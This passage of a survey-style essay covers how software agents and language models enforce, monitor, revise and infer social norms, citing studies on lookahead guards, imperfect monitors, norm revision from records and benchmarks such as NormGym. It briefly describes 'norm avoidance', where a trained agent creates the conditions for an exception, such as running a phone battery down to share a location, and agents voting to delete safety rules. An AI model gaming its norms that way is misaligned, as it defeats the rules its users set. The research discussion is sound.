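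MUSA could look for such clashes earlier by testing whether both norms could ever apply at once. A diabetic guest who has exercised is easy to foresee. But this test would also flag many pairs of norms that never apply together in practice, and the manager might start to ignore the warnings. Ribino and colleagues demonstrated their system in a few simulated scenarios and did not measure how often either problem would occur.

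*VEPA* (2026) applies acceptance checks to the rules of language-model agents. A language model proposes changes to a formal policy, and conventional programs admit only policies that have a valid structure and no conflicts. The system also keeps examples that the old policy handled correctly, to detect changes that would make the new policy handle them incorrectly.

### Looking further ahead

An agent that checks only its next step can take a permitted action that makes a later violation unavoidable. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies how far ahead a system must look to prevent this. It uses a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states the system will allow. The guard can check everything that could happen within a fixed number of steps, but no further.

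One of their abstract examples could describe a robot whose battery must never run out. From the hall, the robot can go to a charger or enter a long corridor. If it enters the corridor, its battery will run out three steps after it leaves the hall, and standing still uses power too.

A guard that looks three steps ahead finds the flat battery while the robot is still in the hall, and blocks the corridor. If it looks only two steps ahead, it lets the robot into the corridor, finds the flat battery one step later, and blocks the only way forward. The robot is then in a deadlock, meaning it has no permitted move. In a larger building the guard might need to look much further ahead, up to the length of the longest route that never visits the same state twice.

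For many norms of the form "this must always hold", another method takes less computation. Before the robot sets out, a program lists every state from which all paths lead to a violation. Here, the list contains every state in the corridor. The guard then only checks whether the next state is on the list. Computing the list takes polynomial time, and the enforcement is perfect, meaning it blocks every run that violates the norm and no run that complies.

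When someone adopts a norm at run time, the program has to compute a new list, and the norm may come too late to be enforced. If someone adopts the battery norm when the robot is already in the corridor, no guard can enforce it from there. The robot can only report that it will be unable to comply.

Norms about what must eventually happen cause a different problem. Suppose the robot must visit the pharmacy at some point. If the guard always lets it delay the visit, the robot may never go. Sending it immediately enforces the norm, but also rules out an acceptable visit an hour later. Alechina and colleagues prove that guards can enforce such norms whenever compliance is possible, but in general not perfectly. The guard in effect imposes a deadline that nobody chose, so an assistant would do better to ask the user for one.

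### When the system cannot see everything

Guards also need information about the system's current state. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) consider monitors that can't observe everything a norm refers to. In their example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 miles per hour, and cars can travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. A car at 80 is therefore identified as violating the norm, but the verdict for a car at 60 or 70 is "undefined".

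If a better camera is too expensive, the authority can replace the norm with the closest one that the camera can check, which is a limit of 70. Anyone who violates the new norm has also violated the original one, so nobody is punished unfairly, but drivers at 70 escape punishment. Alechina and colleagues give a general procedure for finding such replacements, and prove that no other replacement that avoids unfair punishment would catch more violations. The procedure can take exponential time.

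This is the right way to err when a violation leads to a fine. But for an alert about a grandfather with dementia, a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. Suppose he should stay within 200 metres of home and his phone's position can be wrong by up to 50 metres. If the app allowed for error as the speed camera does, it would alert the family only when the phone appears to be more than 250 metres away, because only then has he certainly left the area. For his safety, it should alert them when the phone appears to be more than 150 metres away, because he might have left.

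Observation also uses resources. Location readings drain the phone's battery, for instance, so an app can't take them constantly. In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, Criado proposes a monitor that chooses which resources to deploy and uses the incomplete information it gets to check compliance.

An agent that has filtered its plans still needs monitoring, because a compliant plan can have unexpected effects. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes software engineering agents that check their goals, plans and finally actions against norms that people can update. In one example, an agent follows an acceptable plan for logging events, but a badly configured library also records users' internet addresses. The agent detects the privacy violation while the plan is running and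 removes the data. Dam and colleagues have built the core of these agents but have not yet evaluated how well the agents reason about norms.

### Agents that learned their behaviour in training

A filter can apply a new norm immediately because the norm is separate from the program that makes the decisions. Reinforcement learning tends to remove this separation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* proposes a pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, in which an adapted version of the Jiminy adviser determines whether a norm applies in the current situation. The pipeline converts the result into a training signal, and the agent learns to do its task while putting compliance first. It can also learn exceptions, so a trained agent may behave differently when the circumstances change.

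A norm that people add after training is a harder case. Consider a simple learner, not the one in the thesis, that keeps a single value for each action and updates it after every attempt:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Suppose the learner assigns a value of 5 to sharing a location and 2 to keeping it private, and a new ban changes the reward for sharing to −5. After sharing three times, the learner has lowered the value of sharing only to 2.29, which is still above 2, so it shares again. The value then drops to 1.56, and the learner switches to keeping the location private, after breaking the ban four times. A learner that ranks compliance above reward could switch sooner, but it would still need some training on the new norm.

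According to the thesis, its architecture is difficult to apply to systems already in use, partly because someone has to state the facts about each situation explicitly. It also offers no formal guarantees about the trained agent's behaviour. Another difficulty is what the thesis calls norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits its norms, for example by creating the conditions for an exception. An assistant that may share Mary's location when her battery is low could learn to run the battery down.

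When a norm must take effect before an agent can be retrained, a designer could treat the agent as Dec and put van Riemsdijk and colleagues' filter around it. The filter also needs explicit facts, but only those that the new norm mentions.

### Language models given new rules during a task

A language model can read a new norm in the middle of a task without retraining, but it may not act on it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a map service. Users added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail, by default 60% of the way through the agent's original run.

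In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message, but it left the old starting point in the route form and answered for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent changed the form and had the site recalculate the route.

Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 actions of receiving an added requirement, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Most of the progress came in the first ten actions. The comparison runs never received the new information, so these scores don't show how much of the failure was due to difficulty in changing course rather than difficulty with the task itself. The six models date from 2025, and the updates were details of a task rather than norms about other people.

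A model must also keep following a change after adopting it. Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on conversations in which users add and replace requirements. Over 30 turns, the share of replies that met every current requirement fell by 16 to 33 percentage points. Yang then trained the models to begin their reasoning by listing each instruction and its status, such as active, replaced, revoked or expired. For example, a request to skip a table "just this once" suspends the earlier instruction instead of cancelling it. This training reduced the decline to 2.5 to 3 points.

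This supports giving a model an explicit list of the norms in force, although some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. Another training method, focused on complex single instructions, did better on a test in which users never withdraw a requirement.

Yang also distinguishes violating a current instruction from continuing to follow one that no longer applies. The second error can be impossible to detect. If a user lifts a ban on writing in the first person and the next reply doesn't use "I", nobody can tell whether the model is still obeying the ban.

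The kind of rule also matters. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two deployments of the same model as an agent that helps people reflect. When the instructions differed on something countable, such as reply length, the agent's behaviour differed accordingly. Instructions about its manner, such as whether to challenge people, had only a partial effect or none. The deployments also had different users, and nobody changed the rules during a session, so this is indirect evidence about new norms. Still, it suggests that a parent who tells an assistant to "be less pushy" should expect less change than one who limits it to two reminders a day.

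For rules that a program can check, enforcement outside the model works better than text alone. *MetaAct* (2026) gives agents the same rules both as text and as executable constraints, checks that block a forbidden action before it happens. Stating a rule in the prompt left violations largely unchanged. Sending the agent a message whenever it triggered a rule improved its task performance but did not prevent every violation. The executable constraints stopped the violating actions, much as van Riemsdijk and colleagues' filter does.

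*TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's correction of a coding agent into a rule with conditions and exceptions and, where possible, into a check on later tasks. Depending on the stage, the check can reject an action or request a revised reply. On one benchmark, the methods compared violated users' preferences at rates from about 35% to nearly 100%, while their task scores differed by only two points. A developer who measured only task success would miss most of the difference between them.

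The system learns its rules in the background, and they become available in later turns. Until then, a user who has just corrected the agent has to rely on the model to follow the correction as text.

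## Revising norms from records of what happened

People can obey a norm without achieving its purpose. Suppose Mary's parents set a nine o'clock curfew on school nights so that she gets enough sleep. A month later she is still tired. If she has been coming home at eleven, her parents need to find out why she ignores the curfew, and perhaps enforce it. If she has been home by nine every night but stays up on her phone until midnight, enforcing the curfew won't help, and they need a different norm.

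Software can help to tell these cases apart if it records both what people did and how things turned out. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, compare how often agents obey the norms with how often the system meets its objectives. The four combinations call for different responses:

| | Objectives met | Objectives missed |
|---|---|---|
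| Agents mostly obey | Keep the norms | Look for a norm that does harm when agents obey it, or for something the norms leave out |
| Agents mostly disobey | Ask whether the norms are necessary | Find out whether obedience would help before enforcing it |

If people often break a norm and its objectives aren't met, that doesn't show that the violations caused the failure. If Mary is just as tired after nights when she gets home by nine, enforcing the curfew won't help her sleep.

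### Learning whether obedience helps

The 2020 program learns a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of the variables pointing to it. The example is a busy road. Context variables, such as the density of traffic, point to the norms and to the objectives, and the norms also point to the objectives. A monitor records the context, whether drivers obeyed each norm, and whether the system met each objective. From these records, the program estimates whether meeting the objectives O is more likely in a given context when drivers obey a norm N:

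P(O | N obeyed) > P(O | N violated)

If so, the program searches for a sanction that will reduce violations, and if the inequality is reversed, it searches for one that will increase them. The 15 km/h limit that kept law-abiding drivers from finishing in time is an example of the second case.

The program chooses the new sanction using an estimate of the agents' preferences, including the most that each type of agent would pay to behave as it likes. A driver has a reason to speed if she prefers speeding and can afford the fine. The number of drivers with a reason to speed is an upper limit on violations, because slow traffic may prevent some of them from speeding.

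Suppose a speed limit carries a fine of 1, and the city wants to meet its traffic objective at least 80% of the time. The monitor has 100 records from one context:

| What drivers did | Records | Objective met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the limit | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Violated the limit | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 66% |

Obedience helps, so the program should reduce violations. If v is the share of records with a violation, and the success rates of 90% and 30% stay the same, the city meets its objective with probability

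0.9(1 − v) + 0.3v = 0.9 − 0.6v

Reaching 0.8 requires v to fall from 0.4 to about 0.17. Suppose a quarter of drivers would pay up to 2 to speed, another quarter would pay up to 1, and the rest would pay nothing. A fine of 1 leaves up to half of the drivers with a reason to speed, a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none.

A strategy that calculates only the direction of the change would raise the fine to 2, since 25% is lower than the current 40%. If all the drivers with a reason to speed did so, the city would meet its objective 75% of the time, and the program would have to revise the fine again. A strategy that also calculates the size of the change would raise the fine straight to 3, which could be harsher than necessary. If slow traffic kept violations to 15% at a fine of 2, the city would meet its objective 81% of the time. The program can't measure this until it has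 tried that fine.

The calculation also treats a correlation as a cause. On a crowded road, drivers obey the speed limit because they can't go any faster, and journeys take too long because the road is crowded, so obeying the limit appears to make journeys longer. The network can separate crowded roads from empty ones because its designer included traffic density as a variable, but it can't correct for a cause that nobody recorded.

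### The ring-road experiments

Dell'Anna and colleagues compared six strategies for revising norms in a simulation of a two-lane ring road with 40 or 80 cars. One norm set a maximum speed and the other a minimum distance between cars. The objectives were short lap times and few stationary cars. They ran twelve experiments, combining three populations of drivers with four pairs of norms. Each norm could carry a sanction from 0 to 3, which gives 16 combinations in each of two contexts and 256 (16 × 16) settings in all. They started every strategy from each setting and counted the revisions it needed to find an acceptable one.

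In the easiest experiment 62.5% of the settings were unacceptable, and in the hardest 98.8% were. The paper reports these figures as the average share of settings that a search without any information would explore, but a random search would usually succeed much sooner. If k of the 256 settings are acceptable, trying untested settings at random takes 257/(k + 1) − 1 revisions on average. The next table compares that average with the results of two of the strategies, one that works out only a direction for each norm and one that calculates the size of the change for both norms together.

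| Acceptable settings | Random search | Direction only | Size of change, both norms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 84 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 35.7 | 5.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 20.6 | 12.2 |

The learned network saves almost no revisions when many settings would work, but it saves many when very few would, and calculating the size of the change then becomes worthwhile. The benefit depends on how the change is calculated. A strategy that calculated the change for each norm as if the other would stay the same, and then changed both, needed 52 revisions in the hardest experiment, not many fewer than random search.

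The researchers set a different standard for an "acceptable" setting in each experiment to vary the difficulty, and in one experiment a setting passed if the system met its objectives only half the time. The program also had a perfect estimate of the drivers' preferences, which never changed, and its monitor detected every violation.

The main limitation is that the program can change only the sanctions. If obeying a rule does harm, the program can lower the fine until more drivers break the rule, but it can't change the rule itself, which would be the better fix. If obeying the rule helps and agents already obey it, but the system still misses its objectives, Dell'Anna and colleagues conclude that the designers have probably overlooked some aspect of the system. Changing the sanctions can't correct that oversight.

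### Searching for a norm that separates good from bad

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a later method that changes the norm itself and needs no information about preferences. It revises prohibitions that have a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline, like the norm schemes for conference papers. For example, a car that reaches the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

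The method works from traces, which are recorded sequences of states. Here, each trace describes one vehicle's journey. A person or another program labels every trace good or bad, and the method does not need the reasons for the labels. It looks for a norm that the good traces comply with and the bad ones violate. The norm's accuracy is the share of traces it sorts correctly.

Suppose the present norm forbids every vehicle to exceed 100 km/h on a stretch of road, and someone has labelled four journeys:

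| Vehicle | Top speed on the stretch | Label | Present norm | Sorted correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 95 | Good | Complies | Yes |
| Car | 110 | Good | Violates | No |
| Truck | 95 | Bad | Complies | No |
| Truck | 110 | Bad | Violates | Yes |

The present norm is 50% accurate. Relaxing it to cover only trucks raises this to 75%, because the faster car now complies. Strengthening it to forbid any speed over 90 leaves the accuracy at 50%, because it then correctly prohibits the slower truck's journey but wrongly prohibits the slower car's. Forbidding trucks to exceed 90 classifies all four journeys correctly. This change is an alteration, so neither relaxing nor strengthening the norm could have produced it.

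The program finds candidates by narrowing or broadening part of the norm with facts from the recorded states, such as the type of vehicle or a speed. It then selects the most accurate combination, but it limits how many facts it combines, so it may miss the best norm. Because the original norm is also a candidate, a revision can't lower accuracy on the records used to make it.

### The highway experiment

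The researchers simulated a ten-kilometre highway 100 times, each time with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed norm. Three-quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it. A journey was labelled good if the vehicle never emitted more than 100 grams of carbon dioxide per second and finished within 450 seconds, which requires an average speed of at least 80 km/h. The revision program received only the labels, good or not good.

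| Norms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 54% |
| Relaxed | 56% |
| Strengthened | 75% |
| Altered in any direction | 78% |
| Altered, but chosen at random from the candidates | 51% |

Most candidates are no improvement, as the last row shows, so the program must compare them against the records. Strengthening norms helped far more than relaxing them because the original norms were mostly too lax. On average, 44% of journeys were bad but complied with the norm.

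The original norms are a weak standard of comparison, because a rule that permitted everything would have scored 52.5%, the share of journeys that were good. When the researchers held back a quarter of the journeys from each simulation, the altered norms also scored 78% on those, against 53% for the originals. On new journeys from a highway with no norm in force, the altered norms scored 59% against 50%. Much of what the program had learned was therefore specific to the traffic that the original norm had produced.

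With two norms, one on speed and one on distance, the program can revise each separately or choose the pair that works best together. Separate revision raised the norms' average accuracy from 50% to 74%. But even when each norm is more accurate, the two can forbid different good journeys, so fewer of them comply with both. When the program chose the norms as a pair, more good journeys complied with both, though more bad journeys did too.

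The experiment measured how well the revised norms sorted recorded journeys. It did not test whether enforcing them would reduce emissions or make journeys faster. Drivers would respond to a new limit, and their responses could change which journeys were good.

Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a problem that follows from this. Suppose a limit of 40 km/h covers the whole highway. A driver who obeys it takes 900 seconds, twice the time allowed, and holds up everyone behind, so every journey in the records is bad. The most accurate norm forbids all of them. The program therefore makes the limit stricter, although the obvious remedy is to raise it. To avoid this, the program would need records of what happens under different norms, and perhaps under none.

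### Why a perfect norm is hard to find

Sometimes no norm of this form can separate the traces. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, give an example with three states. A family might fill it in like this:

- Good: park, street, home
- Bad: park, park, street, home

The bad evening differs only in that Mary stayed at the park longer. A conditional prohibition is violated when a state that meets its condition is followed by a forbidden state, with no deadline in between. How often a state occurs makes no difference, so any such norm violated on the bad evening is also violated on the other one. The family would need to record something else, such as the time, to tell the two evenings apart.

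Even where a suitable norm exists, finding one is NP-complete, for obligations as well as prohibitions. The proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. The proof turns any 3SAT problem into a set of traces with two special states for each variable. A prohibition can sort these traces only if exactly one of each variable's two states counts as a deadline, and which one it is determines whether the variable is true or false. A fast method for finding norms would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

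People who have accepted a norm may tolerate a small amendment more readily than a new rule, but finding the smallest change that makes the norm fit the records is also NP-complete.

For a small set of facts, a program can try every possible norm. If the records contain n different states, it can include or leave out each one in the condition, the forbidden states and the deadline, which gives 8ⁿ possibilities. Five states give 32,768, which a phone could check, but twenty give more than a quintillion. The 2022 method stays fast by considering only some of the possibilities, so it isn't guaranteed to find a perfect norm or to show that none exists. A family or an organisation can still use the program to check a proposed norm and list the evenings or journeys it would sort wrongly.

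### Norms that start from a conflict or a complaint

IRON, a program by Morales and colleagues, synthesises norms while the system is running and does not need labelled records of whole journeys. When the agents' behaviour leads to an undesired state, IRON creates norms that forbid particular actions in particular situations, and it tries to keep the set of norms compact. In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023) criticise this line of work for considering only a short stretch of history before each conflict, and IRON in particular for being unable to reason about how norms depend on one another.

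They also object that existing methods revise norms for the system's goals, even if this prevents individual agents from reaching their own. In their design, a revision starts when an agent complains:

1. The agent reports what it did, what happened and what it had expected.
2. A synthesiser, a program responsible for a group of agents, collects up to seven states from around the time of the action. It turns them into examples of what should and should not happen.
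3. A learning program searches for a change to the rules that fits these examples.
4. The other synthesisers check whether their own agents could perform the same action successfully under the new rules, and vote.
5. If a majority agrees, an agent called the Oracle checks the proposal against a list of changes that it must reject.

The change can affect any kind of rule that the designers have marked as revisable, including constitutive rules. Morris-Martin and colleagues tested the design on agents that explore rooms in a building. They planted a fault in the rules and ran each of four experiments eight times:

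| Fault | Correct repair | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room commits a violation | Delete the rule | 6 of 8 |
| No rule records that an agent is in the room it has entered | Add the rule | 5 of 8 |
| A room's limit on numbers applies even during a meeting | Add an exception | 8 of 8 |
| The first fault, plus an impossible condition in another rule | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 of 8 |

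The failures occurred because each synthesiser had information only about its own agents, and the missing states sometimes included the action's effect. In three runs of the second experiment, the search never finished and the researchers had to stop it by hand.

In the third experiment, some proposals deleted the limit on numbers. They passed the vote because the voters consider only whether their agents could do what they wanted. Only the Oracle's list stopped these proposals. Rules that exist for safety, or to protect someone outside the group, will often look like obstacles to those who complain about them, so without the Oracle the design would tend to remove them. The agents were also unusually simple complainants, since they always obeyed the norms and attributed anything unwelcome that happened to the rules.

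The methods differ in what starts a revision and in what they can change:

| Method | What starts a revision | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction revision | The system misses its objectives too often | The size of a sanction |
| Data-driven revision | Someone supplies labelled traces | A prohibition's condition, forbidden state or deadline |
| IRON | Agents' actions lead to an undesired state | The set of forbidden actions |
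| Agent-directed synthesis | An agent complains | Any rule that designers have marked as revisable |

### Who decides what counts as success

None of these methods represents the values that a norm serves. Each revises norms according to a measured objective, a label, an undesired state or a blocked action, which someone has to choose beforehand. For example, the objectives for the ring road are the city council's, and the researchers chose 450 seconds as the threshold for an acceptable time on the highway.

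Revising norms from records gives no weight to anything the records leave out. If a location app measures success by how often Mary's parents can find out where she is, its records will always favour more sharing, because no entry shows how sharing reduces her independence. The program would find that people obey her agreement to be invisible at school but that the agreement fails by this measure, and it would correctly propose, by the same measure, to remove it.

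Asking people for labels brings in more of what they care about, but they may disagree. Suppose Peter and Mary each label the same 20 evenings:

| | Mary: good | Mary: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Peter: good | 12 | 1 |
| Peter: bad | 5 | 2 |

If the five evenings that only Peter disliked were those when Mary stopped sharing her location at a friend's house, a program that used his labels would propose to ban doing so, while one that used hers would not. More such records would not settle this, because Peter and Mary agree on what happened but disagree on whether it was acceptable. The program could revise norms from the 14 evenings on which they agree and refer the other six back to the family, whose rules of change determine who may approve an amendment.

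### How soon to judge a new norm

A program that reads records too soon after a change can draw the wrong conclusion. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), some norms stay fixed for decades while others change quickly, and a change often accelerates because people follow norms that others already follow. The paper cites a 2018 experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25% of the group. A program that measured adoption at 20% and concluded that a new norm had failed might withdraw the norm shortly before it would have spread.

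Slow adoption can also mean that the norm isn't worth adopting. But in simulations from *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), a more convenient norm replaced an old one only if the added convenience outweighed the agents' wish to conform. Otherwise, the old norm survived even though the new one was better for everyone. A count of who follows a norm therefore doesn't show whether the norm is bad or whether it is good and people are waiting for others to adopt it. To find out, a program could ask people whether they would follow the norm if everyone else did.

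There is no standard waiting period either. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) finds that the mechanisms that make a change possible also affect how fast it happens, so a period that suits one group may be too short for another. Its model covers only conventions without sanctions or authorities. A 25% threshold also means little in a family of four, where one person already reaches it. The timing problem is more serious in a workplace or an online community than in a family.

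### From simulated traffic to human agreements

Traffic suits these methods unusually well because thousands of drivers make similar journeys, sensors measure the results within minutes, and an authority can change a fine without asking each driver. A family has far less data, perhaps 20 school nights a month. Suppose Mary kept her curfew on 15 of those nights and was rested after 12 of them (80%), and broke it on the other five and was rested after three (60%). The curfew seems to help, but if she had been rested after four of the five late nights instead of three, both rates would be 80%.

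Searching for new norms in so few records is even riskier. Given records of 20 evenings, a program that can combine weekdays, places and companions will nearly always find some rule that fits, such as a ban on seeing one particular friend on Tuesdays. The highway program had 1,500 journeys for each revision, and its norms still did 19 percentage points worse on independent traffic.

The simulated drivers also lacked most of the reasons people have for keeping an agreement. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that a norm with a sanction of zero has no effect on anyone in the ring-road model, and they note that this ignores how a violation affects relationships between agents who share moral values. Most family agreements carry no fine, and people keep them because breaking them would hurt or disappoint someone. A program built on the same assumption would misjudge nearly all of these agreements.

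People can also learn how the program revises norms and try to influence it. If Mary knows that a month of perfect punctuality will make the app propose a later curfew, she may be punctual for that month only. Peter could label evenings as bad to get a stricter norm. The simulated drivers responded to fines but never tried to influence the next revision.

Collecting better data raises its own problems. A researcher can switch off a speed limit in a simulation to see what happens without it, but Mary's parents would have to suspend a rule that they believe keeps her safe. Some results, such as whether Mary trusts her parents more than she did a year ago, also arrive too slowly to guide weekly changes.

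A family can still compare obedience with results, which takes only a few honest records and no search. An app could report that Mary kept the curfew on 15 nights and was tired after three of them, and ask whether the curfew has another purpose as well. Her parents may answer that they also want to have dinner with her. They never entered that purpose, and the app could not have found it in its records.

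## Inferring unstated norms, and how conventions form among agents

Families follow many norms that nobody has stated. Everyone may know not to phone the grandfather between two and three, although no one remembers making that rule. A new daughter-in-law learns it by noticing when people call him and how they react when she calls during that hour. An assistant that accepts only stated norms would keep putting calls through until someone complained.

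### Working out a rule from what people do

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, treat the newcomer's problem as statistical inference. Their agents start with a list of candidate norms and update the probability of each by Bayes' rule:

P(norm | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | norm) × P(norm)

The last factor is the agent's belief before the observation. The preceding factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the observed behaviour if the norm exists. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the products to add up to 1.

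To calculate a likelihood, the agent works out the value of each action to someone who follows the norm. It assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(value), so they usually but not always do what is best for them. For example, a diner in an unfamiliar cafeteria can carry her tray to a distant rack or leave it on the table. Returning the tray has a value of −1.4 because of the walk. Leaving it has a value of 0 if there is no rule, and −3.6 if a rule requires her to return it. Without the rule, she returns the tray with probability e^−1.4 / (e^−1.4 + e^0), or about 0.2. With the rule, the probability is e^−1.4 / (e^−1.4 + e^−3.6), or about 0.9.

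A newcomer might consider three possibilities: there is no rule, everyone must return their tray, or only staff must. Suppose also that someone who breaks a rule gets a rebuke with probability 0.4, and someone who breaks none gets one with probability 0.02. The newcomer now sees three things happen:

| | No rule | Rule for everyone | Rule for staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
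| Likelihood that a staff member returns a tray | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Belief after seeing it | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| Likelihood that a visitor leaves a tray | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Belief after seeing it | 28% | 8% | 64% |
| Likelihood that another diner rebukes the visitor | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Belief after seeing it | 11% | 63% | 25% |

In the first step, for example, one product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the other two are each 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The three add up to 0.55, and 0.1 is about 18% of that.

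The visitor's lapse made a general rule look unlikely, but the rebuke made it the best explanation. Most people say nothing even when they see a violation, so without the rebuke the newcomer's belief in a general rule would only have fallen from 8% to 5%. If two more visitors return their trays after the rebuke, the belief rises to 97%, above the 95% at which Oldenburg and Tan count a norm as learned.

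The method assumes that people share norms but have their own desires, so the newcomer can combine evidence from several people. One person who carries a tray across the room may just be tidy, but that explanation is less likely if everyone does it.

The cafeteria example comes from *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019), which tested whether people reason this way. The study asked 200 Americans about two scenarios, one involving a tray and the other litter. In the tray scenario, Bailey leaves a tray on the table while Casey is watching. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey asked Bailey to return it. Three Bayesian models predicted the answers closely, with correlations between 0.944 and 0.981. However, the two that fitted best relied on assumptions about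 norms and desires that the participants' other answers contradicted, so the experiment supports the general pattern more strongly than it supports any one model.

People also infer whom a rule covers. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw sample violations of a new rule among unfamiliar groups. Their conclusions depended on the statistics of the sample and on what they already knew about social categories.

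### A learner that finds too many rules

Oldenburg and Tan tested their method in a simulated orchard, where agents eat apples that regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For instance, the cleaner had to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted, and the farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples. A fourth agent joined them with 68 candidate norms to consider. No agent could punish another, so the newcomer could learn the norms only from how the others behaved.

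The method learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, while earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. By the end it had found 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it had learned were real.

The newcomer inferred some false norms from the absence of behaviour. Because the cleaner did its job, no agent ever moved while the river was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Other false norms came from a shortcut in the calculation. Sixty-eight norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations, too many to compare, so the learner updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one. In the cafeteria, belief in one of the three possibilities reduces belief in the others, but in the orchard the same behaviour can support rules with 30% and 40% thresholds without either weakening the other.

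The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay it and often failed, and the learner could not distinguish a duty that is hard to fulfil from no duty at all. After 300 steps, the learner was on average only 40% confident that the duty existed.

In another experiment, six agents aged, died and were replaced by newcomers who knew none of the norms. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the duties that came with a role disappeared even when agents lived for 600. A young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. Uncertain agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through. Families may lose norms the same way when only one person ever does a job.

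### Learning what "close" means

The orchard's norms have exact thresholds, but many human norms use vague words. For example, a robot should keep a suitable distance in conversation, but what counts as suitable differs between cultures and individuals. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a robot architecture that learns what such words mean while it is running.

In SONAR, some programs process data from cameras and microphones, others combine it into beliefs, and a central program chooses goals and plans. The central program uses obligations and prohibitions such as "greet a person at a social distance whom you have not greeted yet". Other rules give a social meaning to what the robot perceives, or adjust how it acts. For example, if someone is close, the situation is probably personal, and the robot should lower its voice.

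The vague words are fuzzy sets, so a measurement can belong to them by degrees. Two metres might count as "low" distance to degree 0.8 and as "medium" to degree 0.2. When the robot has collected enough examples of a type of situation, it stretches the scale to cover what it has seen and shifts the sets towards the observed average. If people in social conversations stand 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres apart, the centre of "medium" moves towards 1.2. The robot also adjusts the width of the set to how much the distances vary, but it doesn't change the rules.

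Twenty-five adults talked to a small humanoid robot that ran SONAR and to the same robot with its norms switched off. They found the version with norms more enjoyable and trusted it more. That version also started conversations and remarked on objects in the room, so the norms may not fully explain the difference. The researchers switched off the robot's learning for this trial because a single session yields too little data. They tested learning only in simulations, where the robot learned suitable behaviour from relatively few examples.

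Averaging also has a drawback, because the average distance describes what people do, and some of them may be standing closer than the other person likes.

### NormGym: a community with a hidden rule

Language models can already recognize many common norms. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on short stories about familiar norms, such as queueing and not littering. The models were asked what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered more than 96% of the questions about the written stories correctly. All five models did worse when the stories were comic strips.

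Those scores say little about a norm that a model has never met. The 50 norms in *NormGym* (November 2026) are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't rely on what it read in training. They belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
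| Allocation | 11 | People in orange, green and blue shirts must use different doors |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a simulated café with other agents, most of which follow the norm. It has its own goals, such as reaching a chair and then leaving. Agents can always break the norm, but one that does gets a red X for one step and loses 20 points, as much as both of its goals are worth together. After each step, a language model generates a hypothesis about the norm and a confidence level for it.

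The researchers then hold that belief fixed and test it in 300 new episodes, half in the café and half in places the newcomer has not seen, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without any violations.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Goals reached in the café |
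|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
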